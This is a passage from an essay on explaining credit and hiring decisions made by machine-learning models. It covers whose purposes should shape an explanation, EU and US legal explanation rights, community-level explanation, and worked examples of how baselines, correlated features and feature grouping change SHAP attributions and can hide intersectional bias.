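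Nyrup and Robinson deliberately start from the purposes of the people discussing whether a system is explainable, rather than from what its audience happens to want. Those people can then argue about what the audience *should* be able to do, so an applicant's low expectations don't lower the standard. But if everyone in the discussion works for the lender, they may decide that the purpose is to help applicants qualify next time. "Earn 200 dollars more" would then be an excellent explanation, but it would give nothing to an applicant who wanted to show that the lender discriminates. The framework makes this disagreement explicit but, as Nyrup and Robinson say, gives no guidance on how to resolve it.

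The revised version, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), describes explanation as an interaction rather than an expert handing over information, and applies this to feature attribution, interface design and AI lessons in a classroom. It draws on activity theory, which the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Alexei Leont'ev developed to study how people act with tools inside a community that has its own history. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (2020) had already used the theory to analyse automated moderation, and treats explanation as a way for community members to build knowledge of a system together.

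The change matters for attributions because an applicant who can only receive a list of numbers is stuck with the contrast class the lender picked. If she can ask to be compared with her neighbours instead, she can get an answer to her own question. The 2026 paper holds that the quality of an explanation depends both on its faithfulness and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances.

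### Does an explanation answer to the model alone?

Many philosophers would say that all this confuses the act of explaining with the explanation itself. Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon accepted that a speaker has to consider the audience, but they thought that explanation has a core that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. On this view, a theory of explanation should specify what makes an explanation correct, which is separate from whether a given audience finds it helpful. Feature attributions would then be judged only by their faithfulness to the model, and presenting them well would be a later step.

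The best reason to take this view seriously is that people can feel they understand a decision when they don't. Nyrup and Robinson adapt Kitcher and Salmon's example to a case where a model predicts that a coma patient will not recover. The patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation is meant only to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson concede that in this context an account of the stars' positions would count as a good explanation.

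They reply that people almost always want a story that is also true, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. This is right about most conversations, but it makes truth matter only when someone in the conversation cares about it, and a lender might well care more about reducing complaints. It seems safer to require every explanation to be faithful and then choose among the faithful ones by purpose. Van Fraassen, who is sympathetic to pragmatism, also requires answers to be true, and points out that wanting certain questions answered is no reason to believe the theory that answers them.

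An explanation can make sense to the person it concerns and still be false. Dun & Bradstreet Austria sent CK a very good credit rating, which anyone could understand, but the Vienna court saw clear indications that it was contrary to the facts, since the actual profiling had led to her being refused. The court worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if firms could give false ones and nobody could check. CK noticed the problem only because the explanation contradicted the outcome. If the firm had sent her a false account of why her credit was poor, she would probably have believed it.

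*The Right to Explanation in AI* lists four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which include separate requirements that the intended recipient understand the explanation and that it accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. Dhar and colleagues ask for technical faithfulness in explanations for developers and accessibility in those for decision subjects. A designer in a hurry could take this to mean that decision subjects don't need faithful explanations, though Dhar and colleagues presumably don't intend that. Decision subjects are the people least able to notice if an explanation is wrong.

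Faithfulness can't be the whole standard, though, because many different accounts of the same model are faithful. A printout of every weight is completely faithful, and so are both attributions in the worked example. The model doesn't determine which of these to give the applicant, so someone has to choose, and the choice depends on what she needs the explanation for.

### Why decision subjects have a claim anyway

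Standpoint theorists might say that developers should serve decision subjects because of what those subjects know. There are simpler reasons to serve them, which don't require the subjects to have epistemic privilege or even an ordinary epistemic advantage.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People spend much of their lives in institutions, such as workplaces and welfare offices, whose rules they didn't write and can't easily escape. To look after themselves there, they need to know the rules beforehand so they can plan, and to know afterwards how an official applied them so they can point out a mistake or hold someone responsible. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is important enough to ground a moral right to an explanation. The right covers both the rule that produced the decision and what is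 supposed to justify that rule, so it covers the question about postcodes that an attribution can't answer.

A person holds this right even if she is wrong about everything, and so does a wealthy applicant with no experience of discrimination. This makes the right a much firmer basis for owing people explanations than any claim about who knows best. Vredenburgh's argument shows that the lender should explain itself to the applicant in terms she can use, but it doesn't follow that the lender should let her help design the attribution method or judge whether it works, because she would need useful knowledge for that.

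Medical ethics offers a similar argument, that a doctor owes the patient an explanation because she is the patient. Luciano Floridi and colleagues propose adding a principle of "explicability" to the four traditional ones of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and distributing benefits fairly. Critics think those four already cover it, while *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that it should be a separate principle, but the doctor owes the patient an explanation on either view.

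The main objection is that requiring explanations could make decisions less accurate. Nyrup and Robinson report that some critics of blanket requirements think hospitals would have to choose simple models over more accurate ones, and that more patients would fall ill or die as a result. Other researchers doubt that explainability and accuracy conflict this sharply, and methods such as SHAP are meant to let firms explain a complicated model without replacing it. Even if the two do conflict, that is a reason to weigh the right to an explanation against other things, and the balance will differ between a brain scan and a phone contract.

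An explanation also has to be useful to the person who receives it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand the information and use it. The paper calls transparency meaningful if someone can produce it in practice, it connects with people's everyday lives, and it lets them act. A city that published the attributions behind every parking fine could still fail this test if drivers had nowhere to send an objection.

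In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan show how hard it is to meet this standard with a short list of features. They criticize any explanation that presents some features as important and leaves out the rest. Their criticism covers counterfactuals and the reasons that American lenders give, and it also applies to a shortened SHAP list.

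Such explanations assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who hears that her income is too low might take a better-paid job, and then find that the model lowers her score because she has just changed employer. The explanations also assume that the spread of values in the training data is enough to compare changes in different features. But that data doesn't show whether she would find it harder to earn £3,000 more or to stay two more years in a damp flat. The explanations leave out what a change would do to the rest of her life. They also assume that the model will stay the same until she reapplies, that increasing a feature that counts in her favour never lowers her score, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

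Barocas and colleagues conclude that to give an applicant advice that suits her life, a lender would have to find out a lot about it or guess what she can manage. Both are hard to reconcile with respect for her autonomy. Lenders also choose which features to highlight, and they could choose the ones that lead to the most profitable behaviour. Disclosing more would reduce this power but reveal more of the model.

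Several of these gaps concern facts that the applicant knows and the lender doesn't, such as whether she can move house. She doesn't need a critical theory of her social position to know these facts.

### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In CK's case, the judges compared the word for "meaningful" in different language versions of the article. The Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian one to "relevant", while the German and English words can suggest both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

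The Court of Justice of the European Union requires firms to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data they used and how. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which calls for a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". EU law therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A short attribution that describes a simplified stand-in for the model would probably not meet the "actually applied" requirement.

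The right covers only automated decisions, but an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA largely prevents scoring firms from avoiding it by arguing that they merely supply a number. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

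Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the decision based on an AI system's output. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most systems the Act lists as high-risk because of how they are used, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

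A refused applicant probably can't count on Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose date the amendment seems to leave unchanged, but the article depends on a definition of "high-risk" in the postponed part. Lawyers may therefore disagree about when it takes effect.

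American credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must send her an adverse action notice with either the specific principal reasons or a statement that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and still applies in 2026.

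The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without saying how it counted, so a notice can read "length of residence" without telling her whether hers was too short. To choose the reasons, a lender may compare her score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The commentary accepts both baselines, and they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

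### Explaining a decision to a community

Each of these rules gives one person a right to ask about one decision. Suppose forty tenants on an estate each receive a notice that reads "length of residence". Every notice may be accurate, but none shows that the lender has refused nearly everyone with a six-month lease. The expert in CK's case wanted her to see other people's scores so that she could check her own. But those scores are protected data, and the Court's solution is to send such material to a regulator or a judge, who then makes the comparison without the applicant seeing it.

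*A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) argues that this focus on the individual is a Western habit and that explanations should also serve communities. Effoduh draws on twenty months of fieldwork, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and on interviews with 255 people. Hardly any of the AI users Effoduh met there had received an explanation of how their tools worked.

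Some currency dealers in Nigeria's capital wanted a kind of explanation that no attribution method produces. They used an app to forecast black-market exchange rates, and customers asked them where the forecasts came from. The dealers wanted to know who had built the app so that they could point to the builders' reputation. In van Fraassen's terms, their relevance relation concerned the source of the forecasts, not the inputs. That is a reasonable question for someone who can't check the inputs.

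Others needed something closer to an attribution. Kenyan herders used software that diagnosed sick cattle from photographs, and it kept labelling their lean Boran and Sahiwal cows as undernourished. The ideal weights it displayed resembled those of bulkier Western breeds such as Holsteins. The herders suspected that nobody had adapted the model to their animals, but they could not confirm this.

Effoduh mainly proposes employing human explainers, modelled on midwives and griots, the storytellers who interpret history and tradition for communities in countries such as Mali and Senegal. The best example comes from Tanzania, where a women's health organisation used an AI system to interpret ultrasound videos. When the software flagged a possible problem without showing why, or changed its assessment between scans, some of the women became worried or stopped trusting it. The staff, mainly midwives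 and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers for training. They then sat with the patients, explained the measurements and possible errors in Swahili, and told women when they needed a follow-up.

Unlike a printed list, a midwife can find out which question a woman is really asking, correct a mistaken one, and admit that the software might be wrong. Effoduh reports that the women understood and trusted the system better, but gives no measurements. More trust is good only if the system deserves it, since a well-liked explainer could make a bad diagnosis easier to believe. The midwives were useful partly because the developers had told them about the system's limits, and a lender's customer support staff may get no such training.

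A communal explanation might also show what a model leaves out. Effoduh found no credit-scoring tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could account for a *chama*, an informal group, common in Kenya, whose members pay in regularly and draw on the pooled money. A woman who has paid into one for ten years has shown she is reliable, but the models have no input for this. Effoduh suggests that tools should at least disclose which financial culture their training data came from. A chama would be a sensible audience for that disclosure, since its members could compare the model's data on them with their own accounts.

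In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights resolved to study how AI can respect African values such as *ubuntu*, an ethic of shared responsibility and community well-being. Effoduh describes the aim as AI that whole communities can understand. However, the resolution does not give anyone a right to an explanation. A communal right would also raise hard questions about who may ask on a community's behalf and what happens to members who want to keep their refusals private.

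People sometimes build collective explanations without waiting for a right to them. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform kept these workers apart, so they couldn't warn one another about employers who treated them badly. Turkopticon let them pool evidence each had held separately and act together to get better jobs, though it didn't reveal how any algorithm worked. The tenants could pool their notices in much the same way.

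Groups don't always understand explanations better than individuals do. In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) compared how novices made sense of AI explanations in groups and alone. The groups could pool their thinking, but they relied heavily on social dynamics, which presumably means a confident member can mislead the others. People working alone concentrated better but had nobody to discuss the explanation with. An organisation that wants both benefits could let the tenants read the explanation alone before they meet to discuss it.

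## Which choices inside an attribution method decide what a reader can see?

Tenants who compare their attributions can discuss only the numbers they receive, after someone has chosen how to calculate them. Hancox-Li and Kumar make the fullest argument that these choices reflect values, applying feminist epistemology, the tradition that includes standpoint theory, to feature importance.

Feminist epistemologists start from the idea that knowledge is situated, and from Donna Haraway's charge that a scientist who claims to see from nowhere performs a "god trick". Some accounts are still less false than others, but feminist epistemologists tend to prefer several methods to one, to judge a method in the setting where people use it, and to treat inquiry as a conversation.

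By this standard, Hancox-Li and Kumar criticise four habits of explanation researchers: looking for universal axioms, making attributions additive, explaining the model apart from the lives of the people it scores, and packaging the result as plug-and-play software. They object that developers rarely say which values they have chosen. They don't think the methods are useless or that any method could be free of values.

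### From describing the world to predicting it

Statisticians used to rank variables mainly so that they could drop some and get a smaller model that was more likely to describe a real process. In 2001 Leo Breiman argued instead that we can learn more from a black box that predicts well than from a simple model that predicts badly. He therefore defined a variable's importance as the accuracy lost by deleting it.

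In practice, the software shuffles a variable's values among the people in the data instead of removing the variable, then measures how much accuracy falls. Breiman never worked out what he called a "satisfactory theoretical definition" of importance, but shuffling spread anyway because it takes little compute, works with any model, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain. It also creates records of people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's predictions for them count towards the result.

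Hancox-Li and Kumar connect this attitude to Breiman's work as a government contractor, which included a report to the US Air Force, and to clients who cared more about results than understanding. The statisticians Brad Efron and Bruce Hoadley objected to Breiman's conception of importance at the time. Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest that researchers might now recognise more kinds of importance if Efron and Hoadley's side had won.

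The history makes it hard to claim that the current definition was the only one available. But we can't tell from a method's origin whether it works, and plenty of useful statistics came out of military contracts.

### What the axioms require

Designers of newer methods often begin with axioms, properties they require every attribution to have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three for the Shapley value. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that always add the same amount. Dummy gives zero credit to a feature that never adds anything. Additivity requires that when two games are added together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate games.

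Hancox-Li and Kumar concentrate on completeness, the adding-up rule from the worked example:

$$f(x) = f(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

Here $x$ is the person's data, $x'$ is the baseline and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms, and its supporters often cite this uniqueness as a reason to use it. But it is unique only if we require every axiom. Without additivity, we could give zero to the features that do nothing and divide the total equally among the others. The applicant from the worked example would then hear that her income and her postcode contributed 0.25 each, instead of 0.20 and 0.30. Game theorists have called additivity "mathematically convenient". *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that even with all the axioms, the values are unique only for a given model, person and rule for handling hidden features.

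Kumar and colleagues admit that equal division would be a bad way to explain a weighted sum. Completeness and additivity suit such a model very well, because each input makes a separate contribution. They can mislead readers about other models. Suppose a lender's score is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the standardised number of credit accounts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. An applicant with $x=1$ scores 2, so her accounts get an attribution of +2. She knows she has more accounts than most people, and will probably conclude that opening another would help. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in the number of accounts would lower hers.

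The attribution is correct and complete, but it still misleads her about what to do. Completeness also forces the method to divide the effects of feature combinations among separate entries, which can hide intersectional bias. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that people find additive lists easier to read, but if the features don't have separate effects, the list only makes readers feel that they understand.

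Researchers with other concerns choose other axioms. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose five about fairness between groups. One is "epistemic accessibility", whether all groups can understand and act on explanations equally well, and they say no existing metric measures it. They also argue that methods applied to a finished model can't certify that its reasoning is fair, because certifying this requires causal assumptions that observational data can't supply.

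Even closely related methods can rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that work backwards through a neural network to produce a heat map. The simplest treats the explanation as a plain fact about the model. The inventors of another, Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, justified it largely by how convincing its heat maps looked. Integrated Gradients explains an input only by comparison with a reference point, an approach the paper labels "postmodern", which seems a stretch. A user who chooses between the four on speed alone also chooses a standard for what counts as a good explanation.

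### The baseline decides what counts as normal

A baseline determines which facts about a person need explaining. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of a 74-year-old man. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex dominate the explanation. Epidemiologists would be more likely to compare him with other older men, which makes other features more prominent. That comparison is sensible for a doctor, who can't treat the man's age. But if the man suspected an insurer of age discrimination, the same baseline would remove most of his evidence.

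Lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with someone whose values are at or near the maximum, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The paper suggests that a typical accepted applicant would be a more reasonable reference point. It also considers the accepted point nearest to the refused applicant, which would show the smallest change she needs. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) presents a "perfect candidate" as an appealing reference point because non-technical readers can grasp it easily. It also notes that the choice of reference point frames the "narrative" of the Shapley values.

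When the baseline is a perfect candidate, every ordinary fact about an applicant looks like a shortcoming. A baseline of her own neighbours instead hides the facts they share with her. If everyone on her estate has a six-month lease, the lease would get no attribution, like the postcode in the worked example, even if it is the reason the lender refuses all of them.

Kumar and colleagues object to using the average of all applicants as the baseline because there may be no real person with the average prediction, so the explanation may compare an applicant with an outcome that nobody would expect. Many implementations for neural networks use zero as the baseline, which for a loan would mean comparing the applicant with someone who has no income and no address history.

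*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows on credit data that the importance of the variables changes depending on whether the method compares an applicant with everyone, with those who repaid or with those who defaulted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes, much as van Fraassen would, that the comparison group should depend on the question. Software can't infer that question from the data.

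### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Correlated features raise a harder problem. Suppose a lender's risk score is $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ measures how often an applicant has moved home. The lender also records $x_2$, a protected trait such as belonging to an ethnic minority, but the model doesn't use it. Half of all applicants have the trait. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 for the applicant being scored.

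For each set $S$ of revealed features, the software has to fill in the hidden ones. Interventional attribution draws them from the whole population and ignores their correlation with the revealed ones. Observational attribution uses only what is typical of people who share the revealed values:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

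| Revealed | Interventional prediction | Observational prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Moves only | 1 | 1 |
| Trait only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. If we know only that she has the trait, the interventional method still assumes she has moved an average number of times. The observational method takes the average for people with the trait, which is 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives

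$$\phi_1^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

$$\phi_1^{\text{obs}} = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{obs}} = \tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4$$

Someone looking for proxy discrimination may well want the second pair. People with the trait have an average score of 0.8 and everyone else averages −0.8, yet the interventional attribution for the trait is zero. The classic precedent is redlining, in which American lenders refused whole neighbourhoods and so could exclude Black borrowers without asking anyone's race. Kumar and colleagues describe how Philip Adler and co-authors defend counting this "indirect influence" on the grounds that a model that uses other features that predict a trait has information about the trait.

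Critics reply that the 0.4 is misleading, because changing the applicant's recorded ethnicity would not change her score. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly call it paradoxical to give such a feature credit. An auditor who took the 0.4 to mean that the model uses ethnicity would be wrong, and a lender could easily prove it.

The number is also less reliable as evidence because it depends on how strongly the two features are correlated. In this example ethnicity always gets half the correlation, so the same model would look less suspicious in a city where the correlation was lower. As the correlation approaches 1, each feature's attribution approaches 0.5, and the attribution can no longer distinguish a model that uses ethnicity from one that uses house moves.

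Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and observational attribution are both legitimate, but for different jobs. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Interventional attribution gave body mass index no credit, while observational attribution gave it some and gave the other features less. They say observational attribution could help expose a model that depends on a sensitive feature it officially excludes, but that analysing the correlations would do so too.

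For loans they prefer the interventional method. They ranked each applicant's features by both methods and changed the top ones to the population average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because their model was a weighted sum before a final conversion into a probability, and for such a model a feature's interventional value is the effect of moving that feature alone to its average.

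Hancox-Li and Kumar object, following Barocas and colleagues, that few applicants can change one fact about their lives without changing others. This is a good reason not to treat interventional attributions as advice. But they can still correctly show what the model used, which an applicant needs to know to check for an error.

Chen and colleagues prefer the observational method when the model is only a means of studying something else. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which affected the response to a drug, it found more of those 40 than the alternative did. The method can credit a gene that the model doesn't use, but this is acceptable here because the researchers want to know which genes to test next.

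Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between observational and interventional methods as a "catch-22". The observational method needs an estimate of how the features vary together for every possible subset, so the explanation depends on a second model that may have errors. The interventional method tests the original model on combinations of features that cannot occur. If a lender uses debt, income and the ratio between them, for example, the software will combine one applicant's debt and income with another applicant's ratio. No such case appeared in the training data, but the model's output for it still affects the explanation.

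### The dispute since 2025

Researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the observational method. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describes both positions. Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional method for almost every purpose because the observational one confuses association with causation. Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer the observational one for managing risk because it doesn't test the model on implausible cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) discusses the same two-feature function as above and acknowledges the objection to the observational method, but still mainly uses that method.

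Some recent work rejects both options because neither takes account of what causes what. In an example from Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, a model predicts salary from age, education and seniority. The interventional method ignores the fact that education leads to seniority. The observational method includes this effect, but it also treats a degree as evidence about age, although giving someone a degree doesn't make her older. (The "intervention" in the first method is on the model's inputs, not on anyone's life.)

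Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly a reader can misinterpret observational values. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood sugar, so if the reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely to be the reason. A reader could therefore take the observational values to mean that eating more carbohydrates lowers the risk of diabetes. The calculation is correct, and knowing about the breakfast does help to interpret the reading, but a reader needs to know how blood sugar works to see that the breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes.

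Both groups correct the problem by giving the software a diagram of causes, which someone has to draw. Decision subjects' knowledge seems much more likely to help with drawing the diagram than with choosing between the two formulas. For example, a data scientist might leave out an arrow from delayed benefits to missed payments, but the woman whose benefits arrived late could add it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated and interchangeable for prediction, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable if the developer trains the model again, and complete in the sense that it ranks every feature. Their four-line proof, which they also checked in the proof assistant Lean, shows that equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, so any fixed ranking must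 be wrong about one of those models.

In one study's credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change which of the two ranks higher, and therefore the reason a refused applicant receives. In the same study, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable attributions. If a proxy and a harmless feature are correlated and about equally important, an audit of one trained model will flag the proxy about half the time. Switching to observational attribution doesn't help when the two features have equal effects and the same place in the causal diagram.

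Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting ties. This would give a regulator a better picture of the lender's general approach. It works less well for explaining a single refusal, because that decision came from one model, and EU law entitles the applicant to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If that model relied on income, income is the right answer, even if training with another seed would have led to a different one.

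Lenders can also look for proxies without using attributions. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each feature relates to demographic information and then adjusting the inputs. According to the paper, institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", but it isn't clear where to set thresholds that work across groups. The work has links to the lender Upstart, which has an interest in where those thresholds are set. For the applicant above, a direct measurement would be easier to defend than the 0.4, since it doesn't imply that the model uses her ethnicity.

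### What counts as one feature

Developers also decide how to divide the data into features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect of this choice on census data from Virginia with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges without changing the model, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. In some other cases, age moved by as much as 20 places.

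The reason is similar to the baseline effect. Typical values get little credit, and while an age of 30 may be unusual in a lender's data, "under 50" is typical. The importance of race could also fall to almost nothing when Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category.

Dividing a feature has effects as well. Suppose the lender in the first worked example adds the applicant's council district, which in its data always matches her postcode. Kumar and colleagues give the formulas for such a duplicate under observational attribution, and with the earlier figures they produce this:

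| | Income | Postcode | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.20 | 0.30 | – |
| Three features | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Her score hasn't changed, and location still accounts for more of it than income does. But a notice that lists only the top reason would now show "income" instead of "postcode".

Someone has to decide whether postcode and district count as one feature or two, and where a range should end, because no formula can determine either. A category such as "less than two years at this address" groups a tenant whose landlord offers only six-month leases with someone who has just bought a house, a problem that people on the estate would see immediately.

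### Software and the alternatives

Most users never face these choices because the software has default settings for them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, use the interventional method by default. Tree-based models are common in British finance, so this default probably decides what many risk teams see. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite a study in which many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but couldn't describe what the charts showed. Good programming practice hides details from users, and in this case those details include the disputed choices.

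Hancox-Li and Kumar propose that marginalised people take part in designing explanations, and that researchers test methods on real problems, with the groups that algorithms disadvantage. They also want researchers to question the usual recipe for a paper, which is to invent a method, prove that it has attractive properties and check that its results "make sense" on a few datasets. They ask anyone who uses a formal framework to state what it leaves out. They also recommend interactive explanations, like those in Gamut, a visual tool that lets data scientists explore a model.

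The remaining proposal is "seamful" design, which leaves the joins visible so that people don't put too much trust in one interpretation. A chart could show more uncertainty for correlated features, or present several explanations side by side. Hancox-Li and Kumar also suggest blocking a chart's most obvious reading and making it deliberately ambiguous. That might help an overconfident data scientist, but a refused applicant has a deadline and needs a clear reason. Printing both pairs of numbers, 1 and 0 beside 0.6 and 0.4, and labelling each pair with the question it answers would be more useful to her.

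### Whose purpose should decide?

Hancox-Li and Kumar are right that we can't choose between these attributions by mathematics alone. Someone first has to decide, based on their purpose, which question to ask, which comparison group to use and which features to include. A provider with a stake in the outcome can choose whichever of several defensible attributions suits it.

The affected group's purpose doesn't automatically take priority, because a risk team looking for a bug and a cancer researcher have legitimate purposes too. Hancox-Li and Kumar's case for pluralism makes that priority harder to defend, because if no perspective is universal, the affected group's isn't either. Members of the group may also disagree, since an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs different numbers from a neighbour who is preparing a discrimination complaint.

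Hancox-Li and Kumar base a special role for marginalised people on the claim of epistemic privilege, which they cite but don't test on feature attribution. The provider's conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else examine its choices, but an independent auditor could do that. Decision subjects would need to add something the auditor lacks, most likely knowledge of which comparisons are fair, which categories make sense and what causes what.

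## How can a standard attribution report hide bias against a small group?

An auditor can run the right software and still miss a pattern of discrimination they have never heard of. In *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a hiring system to show how this could happen. They argue from this example that technical experts can't reliably find bias without help from the people it affects.

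The bias in their system is intersectional, meaning that it affects people who have two traits together but not people who have only one of them. Courts have missed this kind of bias too. In 1974 every Black woman at a General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis lost her job. Emma DeGraffenreid sued, and the judge dismissed the claim because the company still employed women and Black people, although the women were white and the Black employees were men. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to set out the theory of intersectionality.

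### A report that found nothing

Huang and colleagues generated data on 120 imaginary applicants with five features: teamwork skills, relevant experience, willingness to work night shifts, gender and race. They trained a neural network to reproduce the hiring decisions in the data and explained its outputs with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model. Then they computed the usual summary, a global attribution averaged over all the applicants. Willingness to work night shifts and experience ranked highest, while gender, race and teamwork appeared minor.

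A technical team would probably have stopped there, because a team that investigated every small value would spend most of its time on noise. Huang and colleagues also trained a network on data with no racial or gender bias, and SHAP still gave race and gender small values, because training and sampling both involve some randomness.

But the data behind the first network contained a strong bias against Black women and none against Black men, white men or white women. The system rejected all ten Black women among the applicants, compared with 72% of applicants overall, though their qualifications were on average identical to those of the other groups. When Huang and colleagues averaged the attributions over these ten women alone, the values for race and gender were much higher.

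### Where the bias goes

A smaller model makes it possible to follow the numbers. Let $B$ be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, let $W$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let the system's recommendation be

$$f = 1 - B \cdot W$$

Everyone gets a 1 except Black women, who get a 0. Suppose 29% of applicants are Black, 29% are women, and the two traits are independent. Black women then make up about 8.4% of applicants, almost the same share as ten out of 120.

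Before we know anything about an applicant, the expected recommendation is 0.916. If we learn only that she is Black, it falls to 0.71, because 29% of Black applicants are women. Learning only that she is a woman also gives 0.71, and learning both gives 0. Averaging over the two orders, each trait gets

$$\phi = \tfrac12(0.71-0.916)+\tfrac12(0-0.71) \approx -0.46$$

The same calculation for everyone else gives this:

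| Applicant | Share of applicants | Recommendation | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 8.4% | 0 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Black man | 20.6% | 1 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| White woman | 20.6% | 1 | +0.19 | −0.10 |
| White man | 50.4% | 1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Race and gender fully determine this model's decisions, yet each has an average attribution of only 0.12 in the summary. If a single test determined the outcome and half the applicants passed it, its average attribution would be 0.50.

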